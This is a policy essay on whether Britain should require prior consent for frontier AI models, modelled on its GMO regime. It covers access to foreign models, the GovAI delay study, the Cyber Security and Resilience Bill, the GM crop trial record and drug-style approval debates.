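When Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected compulsory testing on 6 December 2026, he pointed out that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and later in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He said a legal step would be counterproductive if Britain lost access to those models as a result. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and making the risks disappear.

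Constantin (2026) reports in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* that Reynolds also thought proposing rules with nobody to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. Officials worry that AISI could lose its early access to American models if the UK created a regulator. AISI would then know less about new models than it does under the voluntary system.

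Some developers might ignore a British law and others might withdraw from Britain because of it, though a company that can safely ignore the law has no reason to withdraw. Both have happened with other British rules for the internet. In 2025 the American message board 4chan refused to pay a £20,000 fine from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and sued it in an American court. The image-hosting site Imgur blocked British users the same year, after the data protection regulator announced that it intended to fine Imgur's owner.

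Frontier developers have more to lose in Britain than either of those sites. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there as well as British customers. Reynolds is right that American companies control most of the leading models, but the suggestion that Britain has nobody to regulate is exaggerated.

The worry about AISI is more serious, although its access is already insecure without a law. Narayan (2026) told MPs on 12 October, in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had spent several weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain" early access to the most powerful models. He confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Gemini 4 Argon. A legal right to test would be more dependable than voluntary access that ministers have to renegotiate, provided that developers still brought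 their models to Britain.

Ritchie replies in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI and a new regulator could be separate bodies, with strict limits on what they tell each other. AISI already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators. Strict limits would reassure developers, but they would weaken the regulator if AISI found a dangerous capability and could not report it. A better rule might keep confidential what developers volunteer during early research and require AISI to pass on the results of its formal pre-release tests.

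### How often Britain has missed out

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, provides the best evidence on whether regulation keeps models out of a market. GovAI listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compared each American release with what happened in Europe and used public sources to find the most likely reason for any difference.

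Companies delayed or withheld 7% of the releases in the UK (about 26) and 11% in the EU (about 41). GovAI examined the causes of 68 cases, so it appears to have counted the UK and the EU separately. It tentatively named regulation as the main cause in 56 cases (82%). In nine others, the main cause seemed to be something else, such as a shortage of computing capacity or poor support for European languages.

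The regulation was mostly data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) treats this as the main finding. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed anything, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only the last ten months of the period and were not yet enforceable.

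Several details make the figures less alarming for Britain:

- The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on a general index of capability at the time.
- Meta was responsible for a disproportionate share of the problem. It delayed or withheld about 15% of its releases in the UK and 26% in the EU.
- Delays became less common over the years. In the first five months of 2026 no company held back a publicly released model from either market, although some models were available only to selected organisations.

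GovAI's evidence about what caused the delays is at most suggestive, because companies do not always explain a delay, and those that do may blame a regulator rather than admit that their product was not ready. The comparison between the UK and the EU is more informative, because their data protection laws are broadly similar but the EU had more delays. GovAI attributes this to stricter enforcement and slower guidance in the EU. If that is right, a regulator's speed and clarity can matter as much as the wording of the law.

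The study can't settle the argument about consent, however, because none of the laws it examined required developers to wait for permission. A GMO-style procedure would delay every model it covered unless the developer applied well before the American launch. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should be "calibrated to the risk" of such delays. The past rate of 7% probably understates the delays a consent law would cause, but it gives little support to the fear that companies would abandon Britain altogether.

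A country with no AI law can still lose access to models made abroad. In 2026 US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of its more powerful Mythos. Ritchie complains that the British government had no say in this and no equivalent power to respond with. GovAI thinks American national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

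### How much leverage Britain has

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Whether developers would accept those terms depends partly on money. Suppose a developer earns £1 billion a year from British customers and submits four models a year for review, at £5 million each. If late access to new models also reduced its British sales by 5%, the law would cost it £20 million in reviews and £50 million in sales, or 7% of its British revenue. Leaving the British market would cost it the full £1 billion in revenue.

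A developer might still leave Britain to protect trade secrets that the review could expose, or to discourage larger countries from copying the law. It is more likely to stay but launch later in Britain than in America. Ministers could give it less reason to complain by requiring tests it has already promised to carry out. Ritchie proposes this, since most frontier developers agreed to testing before deployment in the voluntary commitments they made in Seoul.

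Britain's need for the models weakens its position. A country can replace modified soya with ordinary soya, but if it refuses the best AI model it has to use a worse one. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that cyber defenders need the newest models quickly, citing a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, that someone found in October with OpenAI's tools. Giving defenders early access during the review would meet this concern.

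Ritchie thinks people overstate how much protection access to a model gives. Access helps most where defence is easier than attack. Making a dangerous virus may be much easier than stopping one, in which case letting more people use the model could do more harm than good. He also distinguishes dangers that would reach Britain anyway, such as a pandemic, from those a national rule can stop at the border, such as a chatbot willing to discuss sex with children.

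Parliament could also regulate the companies in Britain that host or use foreign models. It could make a cloud provider with British data centres liable for knowingly running an unapproved model, and require banks and hospitals to choose from a list of approved ones. These companies are easy to find and have good reason to comply. But a provider could still serve British customers from Ireland, and these rules would not cover individuals who used a foreign website.

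Ritchie objects to relying on users because thousands of businesses would have to check for faults that only the developer can fix. That is a strong argument against making every hospital test its own model. It is a weaker argument against a rule that hospitals may use only models on the authority's list, because looking up a model takes a minute.

The Online Safety Act again provides a precedent for dealing with a foreign service that defied the law. Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it. People can get round a block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country, but most businesses would not risk building a product on a service they could reach only that way.

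### Relying on other countries' reviews

Britain could avoid much of the delay by accepting a review another country has already done. Its medicines regulator has similarly had a faster procedure since 2024 for drugs that certain foreign regulators have approved, though it still makes the final decision. An AI developer could submit the foreign authority's report, show that it covered the same version of the model with the same safeguards, and answer questions only about risks specific to Britain, such as a weakness in the health service's computer systems.

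Caputo and colleagues recommend that the UK rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. They would apply the law only to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. Relying on foreign regulators is sensible because Britain could then use its own staff mainly for models that no trusted regulator had examined.

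The UK currently has few foreign approvals to recognise, because neither the United States nor the EU requires consent before release. Cooperation could begin with the tests. *Looking ahead Synergies between the EU AI Office UK AISI* (2025) suggests that the two bodies agree on consistent measurements, decide who evaluates what, and meet regularly to interpret the results. It also suggests keeping some work separate where confidentiality or different priorities require it. Without this groundwork, a British minister would have trouble knowing what a foreign approval meant.

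An international agreement would go further, and the government says it wants one. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, is such an agreement for GMOs. Before the first shipment of a GMO meant for release in another country, the exporter must notify that country, which can assess the risks and refuse the import. The United States never joined, but its exporters must still follow the import rules of countries that did.

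Reynolds's argument fits poorly with the order of events. Britain and the rest of the European Community had required consent for about a decade before governments agreed the Cartagena Protocol. Their laws did not prevent a treaty, and gave the negotiators something to build on. Ritchie expects national AI laws to help in the same way, because a country that has already acted has more to offer in negotiations and better evidence of what works. But an AI treaty would be harder to enforce at the border than the Cartagena Protocol, so it would depend more on the United States and China taking part.

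### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government has rejected a general AI law but has sought some power over AI suppliers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. The bill adds data centres to the list of essential services. According to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, it also covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK even if they are established elsewhere.

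In his October statement, Narayan said ministers were considering how the bill could deal with AI cyber attacks and loss of control, including by having near misses reported. The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow.

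Smith reads the amendment much more broadly. She argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based, even if the model was open-weight. The government would then have wide discretion to inspect the developer, test its systems or make it run tests, and could penalise it for refusing. She objects that Parliament had very little time to examine such a power.

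The two accounts are compatible, because ministers can take a broad power for a limited purpose. How far it reaches will depend on the regulations they make under it. Even on Smith's reading, the amendment would not create a consent system. The nearest equivalents in Part VI are the powers to inspect and demand information. The amendment's power would also apply only if an essential service used the model, so a chatbot with no such customers might not be covered at all.

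The bill was not yet law at the end of November. The Commons had considered the Lords amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill would also require regulated organisations to report a significant incident within 24 hours and provide a fuller account within 72 hours. The 24-hour deadline would give officials earlier warning than Defra's consent for its virus trial, which allowed 72 hours.

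### Which powers would still work

The table applies the main GMO powers to foreign companies, assuming that an AI statute defined marketing by where the customers are.

| Power | Foreign developer of a hosted model | Foreign publisher of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before marketing | Strong if the developer wants British customers | Weak, since Britons can download the file from sites abroad |
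| Risk assessment by the applicant | Strong, as a condition of consent | Depends on the publisher's cooperation |
| Continuing conditions | Strong while the developer serves Britain | Almost none after publication |
| Prohibition notice | Can end lawful sales in Britain | Useful mainly against British hosts and businesses |
| Inspection | Needs the developer's agreement or a foreign regulator's help | The authority can download and test the model itself |
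| Fines and prison | Effective only against people or assets within reach | The same, and many publishers have neither in Britain |

Most of Part VI would still work for hosted models, except inspection, because British officials cannot enter a data centre in Virginia. To address this, the authority could make access to the model a condition of consent. It could also require foreign developers to appoint a British representative. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one in the EU, but exempts some open models.

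A publisher of open weights is more likely to obey a British consent law if it has other business in Britain. Amazon has warehouses, data centres and millions of customers there, so it would probably get consent before offering a model like Ergo in Britain. It could still publish Ergo in America, and copies would soon reach Britain. Moonshot AI has much less reason to apply for British consent, and if it were fined and never paid, the authority would look weak.

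No power in Part VI would have let a British authority stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, but the authority could have downloaded the model for testing that day without asking anyone. Within a few weeks it could have told hospitals and banks whether to use the model and warned defenders what attackers could now do with it. If the tests had gone badly, it could also have served notices on British companies that hosted the model.

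## What the GMO regime achieved and what it cost

The case for copying Part VI also depends on whether it worked for GMOs. Ministers have applied it for more than thirty years, which should be long enough to judge.

### The record in figures

The update log for the government's list, *Genetically Modified Organisms*, goes back to 2014 and records 31 applications to release a GMO for research, fewer than three a year. Universities and research institutes made 24 of them, companies made six, and Defra and APHA made one together. Ministers have consented to 28, and the log mentions no refusals. Two of the other three applications date from 2026, and the log gives no outcome for the third, from Cambridge University.

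The lack of refusals does not mean that officials would approve any application. Applicants can change a trial during the review, as Rothamsted did when it shrank its camelina plot, and a company that expects trouble may never apply.

Field trials of GM crops nearly stopped. In the early 2000s scientists grew GM crops in 266 fields for a single government project. The official list *Sites with consent for Part B release of GMOs* (2006) shows no active field trials by June 2006, only vaccine research. The GM Inspectorate (GMI) had one trial to inspect in England in 2014–15. Numbers then recovered a little, and Defra's *Deliberate releases of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)* (2019) lists at least five consents for field trials.

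No British farmer has deliberately grown a GM crop commercially. The EU licensed three types of GM maize in 1997–98, but Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, explained in February 2004 that nobody could grow them because no variety was on an approved seed list (Hansard, 2004). People in Britain have bought GM products from elsewhere, including soya, tomato purée and some maize. Ministers also approved GM carnations, but Defra (2021) marks two of those consents as expired.

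Nobody appears to have documented serious harm to people or the environment from a GM crop trial that ministers approved. The GMI found no risks from the 2014–15 trial. The best-documented problem is stray plants, which in 2003 were a nuisance for some farmers but not a danger to anyone. Defra asked farmers who had grown GM oilseed rape for the government project not to sow ordinary rape in the same fields that year, because plants from leftover seed might have made up more than about 1% of the new crop.

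### The Farm Scale Evaluations

The government project was the Farm Scale Evaluations, which tested crops genetically modified to survive a broad-spectrum weedkiller, which kills almost any other plant. Farmers can spray such a crop late in the season and kill large weeds that other weedkillers would miss. By the late 1990s several of these crops had met most of the regulatory requirements for commercial growing. English Nature, the government's wildlife adviser, worried that insects and farmland birds would go hungry if the weeds disappeared.

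Earlier experiments could not settle this. The ecologist Geoff Squire, who worked on the project, recalls in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that small plots had shown very little effect from the genetic modification itself. Any harm would come from the combination of plant and weedkiller, which nobody had studied on a large scale, even in countries where farmers already grew the crops.

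Three research institutes won the contract and began work in April 1999. They split each field in two, and the farmer grew a conventional variety in the usual way on one half and the GM variety with its matching weedkiller on the other. Both halves had much the same soil, weather and farmer, so a difference that appeared consistently across many fields was probably due to the crop and how the farmer sprayed it. Because farms vary a great deal, the statisticians calculated they would need 60 to 75 fields for each crop. *Automated Discovery of Food Webs from Ecological Data Using Logic-Based Machine Learning*, which reuses the data, gives the final numbers as 68 fields of maize, 67 of spring oilseed rape, 66 of beet and 65 of winter oilseed rape.

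The scientists sampled along lines running 32 metres into each half-field. They counted and weighed weeds, measured how much weed seed fell and how much was in the soil, and collected insects with a suction device. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks* reports that later analyses found the design had more than enough statistical power to detect a change in wildlife.

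Results for the three spring-sown crops came out in October 2003. The table shows the main figures from *Weeds in fields with contrasting conventional and genetically modified herbicide-tolerant crops* (2003) and what ministers did next.

| Crop | Weeds in the GM half, compared with the conventional half | Government's decision in March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Between a third and a sixth of the weight and of the falling seed, and about 20% less seed in the soil afterwards | Oppose growing it as in the trials |
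| Spring oilseed rape | The same | Oppose growing it as in the trials |
| Maize | 82% more weight late in the season and 87% more falling seed | Approve in principle, with conditions |
| Winter oilseed rape | More grasses but fewer broad-leaved weeds, which matter more to wildlife | None, because the results came out in 2005 |

Insect numbers tracked weed numbers. The project's steering committee, quoted in spiked's *GM crop trials* (2003), noted more bees in conventional beet and more butterflies in conventional beet and rape than in the GM versions, but more of both around GM maize at certain times of year. GM maize did better because farmers were already treating conventional maize with atrazine, an extremely effective weedkiller.

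ACRE's advice, reproduced in SeedQuest's *Farm-scale evaluation results* (2004), was that herbicide-tolerant crops from ordinary breeding would probably have had similar effects, yet Part VI would not have applied to them. The crop species also mattered more than the modification, and Beckett told MPs that the best and worst crops for wildlife in the trials were both conventional. Because genetic modification triggered the review, officials studied one group of crops in great detail while farmers could grow others, some of them worse for wildlife, without any review.

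The Farm Scale Evaluations are still the GMO regime's best argument for prior review. They gave ministers good evidence about a technology before farmers had adopted it. Seed companies had no commercial reason to pay for a study of how the crops affected skylarks' food. The project cost about £6 million, or about £22,500 a field, according to BBC News. But the first results took four and a half years, far longer than an AI model stays at the frontier.

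### Approval and withdrawal of Chardon LL

The GM maize closest to the market was Chardon LL, a cattle-feed variety from Bayer CropScience. On 9 March 2004 Beckett agreed in principle to let farmers grow it commercially (Hansard, 2004). She attached two conditions to the existing EU consent, which was due to expire in October 2006. Farmers would have to manage the crop as in the trials, or in some other way that did no environmental harm. The consent holders would have to study how weedkiller use on conventional maize was changing, and submit new evidence if they wanted to renew the consent.

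Bayer also needed separate approvals under seed and pesticide laws. Beckett expected rules on keeping GM and ordinary crops apart to be ready before anyone planted. She also planned to consult on a scheme to compensate neighbours who lost money, paid for by the GM industry. She did not expect any commercial crop before spring 2005.

The Commons Environmental Audit Committee called the comparison between GM and conventional maize invalid because the EU was about to ban atrazine, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). If farmers had to give up atrazine anyway, GM maize might lose its advantage over the conventional crop. The committee wanted the experiment repeated. An analysis in *Nature*, published the same morning as the committee's report, found that the advantage would probably shrink but not vanish. The committee's objection to the method was reasonable, and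 the same problem would arise with AI if an authority compared a new model with one that its developer was about to withdraw.

On 31 March, 22 days after Beckett's statement, Bayer CropScience (2004) gave up on the maize. It said the details of the conditions were still unavailable, and that another open-ended delay would make a five-year-old variety "economically non-viable". A spokesman told eFeedLink (2004) that nobody had yet settled how far the maize must be from other crops, how much cross-contamination was acceptable, or who would be liable for damage.

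Bayer had reasons to blame the government for what was partly a commercial failure. Its spokesman admitted that British demand for feed maize was "very limited", and Mason (2004) reported that rival varieties had overtaken Chardon LL while it waited. Still, the two conditions look fairly mild. Bayer could have met them by telling farmers to copy the trials and by collecting data on weedkillers. Its complaint was mostly about rules that did not exist yet, and nobody would give it a timetable for them.

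A minister can therefore end a product without banning it, perhaps without meaning to. This would happen much faster with AI. If an authority approved a model "in principle" and promised the conditions later, it would in practice be refusing the model without having to give the reasons a refusal requires.

CORDIS's *Bayer decides against GM crop cultivation in the UK* reported that the government took Bayer's decision to mean that farmers were unlikely to grow GM crops in Britain for the "foreseeable future". Farmers in Britain still do not grow them 22 years later.

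### Destroyed crops and public maps

Opponents of GM crops took direct action against the trials. In July 1999 Greenpeace activists, including the organisation's director, Lord Melchett, cut down part of a trial crop of GM maize in Norfolk. A jury acquitted them of criminal damage the next year. Other groups damaged trial sites throughout the Farm Scale Evaluations.

The official register made the sites easy to find. Defra's *Deliberate releases of Genetically Modified Organisms (GMOs)* (2026) still gives a grid reference for each trial, and a six-figure reference identifies a square 100 metres across. Activists might have found many of the fields anyway, because villagers notice trials and talk about them. But without the register, neighbouring beekeepers and organic farmers would also have had to rely on gossip to find out about the trials.

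Squire thinks the project lost very little data to the damage, because the scientists had enough fields to lose a few. By the end, many of the scientists saw the damage much as they saw bad weather. Some of the farmers fared worse and suffered attacks. A trial on a single site has no spare fields, and when Rothamsted tested GM wheat in 2012 and 2013, the fences and guards cost more than the research.

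An AI register should leave out the location of the servers that hold a model's weights, which would be the equivalent of a trial site's grid reference. Neighbours of a wheat trial need to know where it is because pollen travels, but nobody needs a data centre's address to judge whether a model is safe. Publishing the address would also help someone trying to steal the weights.

### Careful system or deterrent

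Admirers of the GMO regime can point to three decades of releases without a serious accident, and to beet and oilseed rape that would have reduced farmland wildlife if grown as in the trials. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Approval and withdrawal of GM crops in the UK* (2004) welcomed the prospect of several years without commercial GM crops. Critics can point to the same absence of commercial crops and conclude that the rules drove away useful research and products. Bayer warned in 2004 that Britain's tough regime could jeopardise adoption of the technology.

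The absence of harm is not enough to decide between them, partly because there have been so few releases. If each of the 28 releases approved since 2014 had carried an independent 10% chance of causing harm, the probability that none did would be 0.9²⁸, or about 5%. The record alone can therefore only just rule out a 10% risk per release. Biologists have good reasons to think the true risk was far lower, but they base this on what they know about plants rather than on the safety record.

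Even thousands of safe releases would not show what the rules contributed, because the releases might have been just as safe without them. That requires a comparison with a country that had lighter rules or none. American farmers have grown GM crops on a vast scale since 1996. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no convincing evidence that foods made from these crops were less safe than other foods, but it found that weeds resistant to weedkiller had become a major problem for farmers. On that evidence, Britain gained little in food safety by waiting, though English Nature's worry about what farmers would spray looks more reasonable.

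Britain's losses under the regime are just as hard to measure. A study by the Prime Minister's strategy unit, which Beckett summarised for MPs, concluded that the GM crops then available offered British farmers only small benefits, though later ones might offer more. Britain therefore probably lost little by not growing Chardon LL. But companies might have developed better crops for Britain if it had seemed willing to grow them, and nobody can know how many.

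Part VI was also not the only reason so few GM crops were grown. Supermarkets had already removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food by about 2000, and a lighter procedure would not have made shoppers want them back. The regime did coincide with a collapse in trials, as critics say, but it is much less clear how many of those trials a different law would have saved.

The record supports only a weaker version of the premise that the argument from precedent depends on. Officials could run the procedure, it produced good evidence at least once, and nothing it let through is known to have done serious harm. No one knows whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and it is probably too late to find out.

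### Drug-style approval for AI

People who want prior approval for AI usually cite medicines as the precedent. In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed a system like that of the FDA, the American drug regulator (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he pointed out that a company can't sell a new drug until it has convinced the FDA, which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. Hinton thinks AI should face at least that requirement. He guessed that one or two years remained before things got much worse.

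Hinton does not want to stop AI, which he thinks would be impossible and, given its value in science and medicine, undesirable, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). He wants to shift the burden of proof to developers, who now release a model and leave everyone else to find out what is wrong with it. They would have to produce the evidence before release, and somebody independent would assess it. A week later, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026) reported on an open letter that called for stronger oversight and for AI breaches to be made public.

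*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, makes the opposite case. It responded to Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, who had said the administration might release advanced models only once they were "proven safe". Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug. The FDA first approved it in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. By some estimates, delays to drugs of this type caused thousands of deaths a year. The newsletter argues that officials are blamed when an approved drug hurts someone, but rarely for patients who die waiting.

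British GM politics fits that pattern rather well. When Beckett approved one crop and opposed two, the Conservative and Liberal Democrat spokesmen both attacked her for the approval, and neither asked what farmers would lose without GM beet. An AI minister would face the same pressure. A duty to publish how long each review took, with an estimate of what users lost by waiting, would at least make those losses visible.

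The newsletter overstates the delay, however. It compares the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months an AI model lasts. Companies spend most of those years discovering the drug and testing it on patients, and the FDA usually takes about a year to decide. The GMO rules allow 90 days for a decision. Delaying a model also differs from delaying a heart drug because people can keep using the previous model. They lose the improvement, which may be large for someone defending a hospital's network but negligible for someone drafting emails.

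Its other main objection is that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and survive a late launch. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which is much more supportive of regulation, concedes that the FDA's hurdles have hindered competition between drug companies. Hinton's billion dollars would make this worse, since a start-up with a good model and £20 million could never apply.

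The GMO rules seem to have burdened research less than marketing. Most applicants for research releases have been universities and public institutes, so the procedure cannot be prohibitively expensive for a small trial. But for marketing, even Bayer CropScience, with annual sales of about €5.8 billion, decided that a small market did not justify the effort. An AI authority could keep reviews cheap for limited releases and reserve the expensive tests for general access and open weights. That would help small developers, but not those planning to publish a powerful model for free.

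AI Now's strongest argument for approval is that the FDA made companies find out how their drugs work, because they could not sell them otherwise. A regulator has much more influence before a product goes on sale than afterwards, when a fine may be just another business expense. But, like Carpenter and Ezell, AI Now doubts that drug-style approval suits general-purpose models, and thinks it fits particular applications better.

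The Farm Scale Evaluations support the point about knowledge, but here the public paid for the research, even though the companies needed the approval. The money came from Defra, the Scottish Executive and a research council, which kept the scientists independent of Bayer. An AI authority funded by developers' fees could get the same independence by choosing the testers itself, but it should not have to justify its budget to the developers. AI Now regards the FDA's duty to account to the companies that pay its fees as a serious weakness.

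### Public trust

Neither side of the drug debate says much about whether the public would believe an approval. Grotto describes GMOs as a technology that promises longer lives and higher productivity, comes mostly from American companies, and that most scientists consider safe, while a few commentators warn of planet-wide catastrophe. This description fits AI almost as well. Grotto concludes from the comparison that experts who are satisfied with a technology's safety cannot assume that everyone else will be.

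In 2003 the British government sponsored a public debate on GM crops, which found general unease and little support for growing them commercially soon. People who had not thought much about the subject were more open-minded, but the organisers suggested that they became more hostile as they learned more. This suggests that a good safety report may not settle an argument.

Ministers approved the maize anyway. Beckett correctly said that the debate had never been meant as a referendum, but the opposition asked what its point had been. An authority that invites comments should say beforehand which decisions those comments can change. ACRE handled its consultation better. It took evidence on the trial results for a month, received 68 submissions, heard 14 of them at public meetings in London and Edinburgh, and published full transcripts.

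The distrust had other causes too. A few years earlier, ministers had assured people that British beef was safe, then had to admit that cattle with BSE had probably infected humans. GM maize also benefited farmers and seed companies, not shoppers. AI developers are better placed in this respect because many people already choose to use chatbots. The comparison with GM maize is closer for people who have AI imposed on them, such as job applicants rejected by a model.

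A consent system could damage trust as well as build it. Defra's approval of its own virus trial may have been sound, but it would look terrible if something went wrong. A British minister who approved a developer's model a week after announcing the developer's new data centre would run the same risk.

### Who would do the reviewing

ACRE is small and its members have other jobs. It can work part-time because it seldom has more than a few applications a year and other people collect the evidence. The Farm Scale Evaluations needed three institutes and hundreds of farm visits, and ACRE then took about three months to produce its advice.

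AISI is a much larger organisation, with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of roughly £66 million a year by 2025. Its workload is likely to be larger too. If five developers each submitted six models a year, AISI would receive 30 applications annually, about as many as the GMO authorities have had since 2014. If it did nothing else, it could devote a little over three staff-years and £2.2 million to each model. That is enough for serious testing, but only about a third of what the government spent on studying how weedkillers affect weeds.

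In practice AISI would have less, because it also does research and advises ministers, though reviewing related models together would save some effort.

A British committee reviewing frontier AI may find it harder to recruit qualified members than to get funding. ACRE can recruit a university botanist who has never worked for a seed company, and its members do not have to give up their careers to serve. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers, used to, or own shares in them. The committee would have to exclude many of these candidates or appoint them and publish their interests, and it would probably do some of each.
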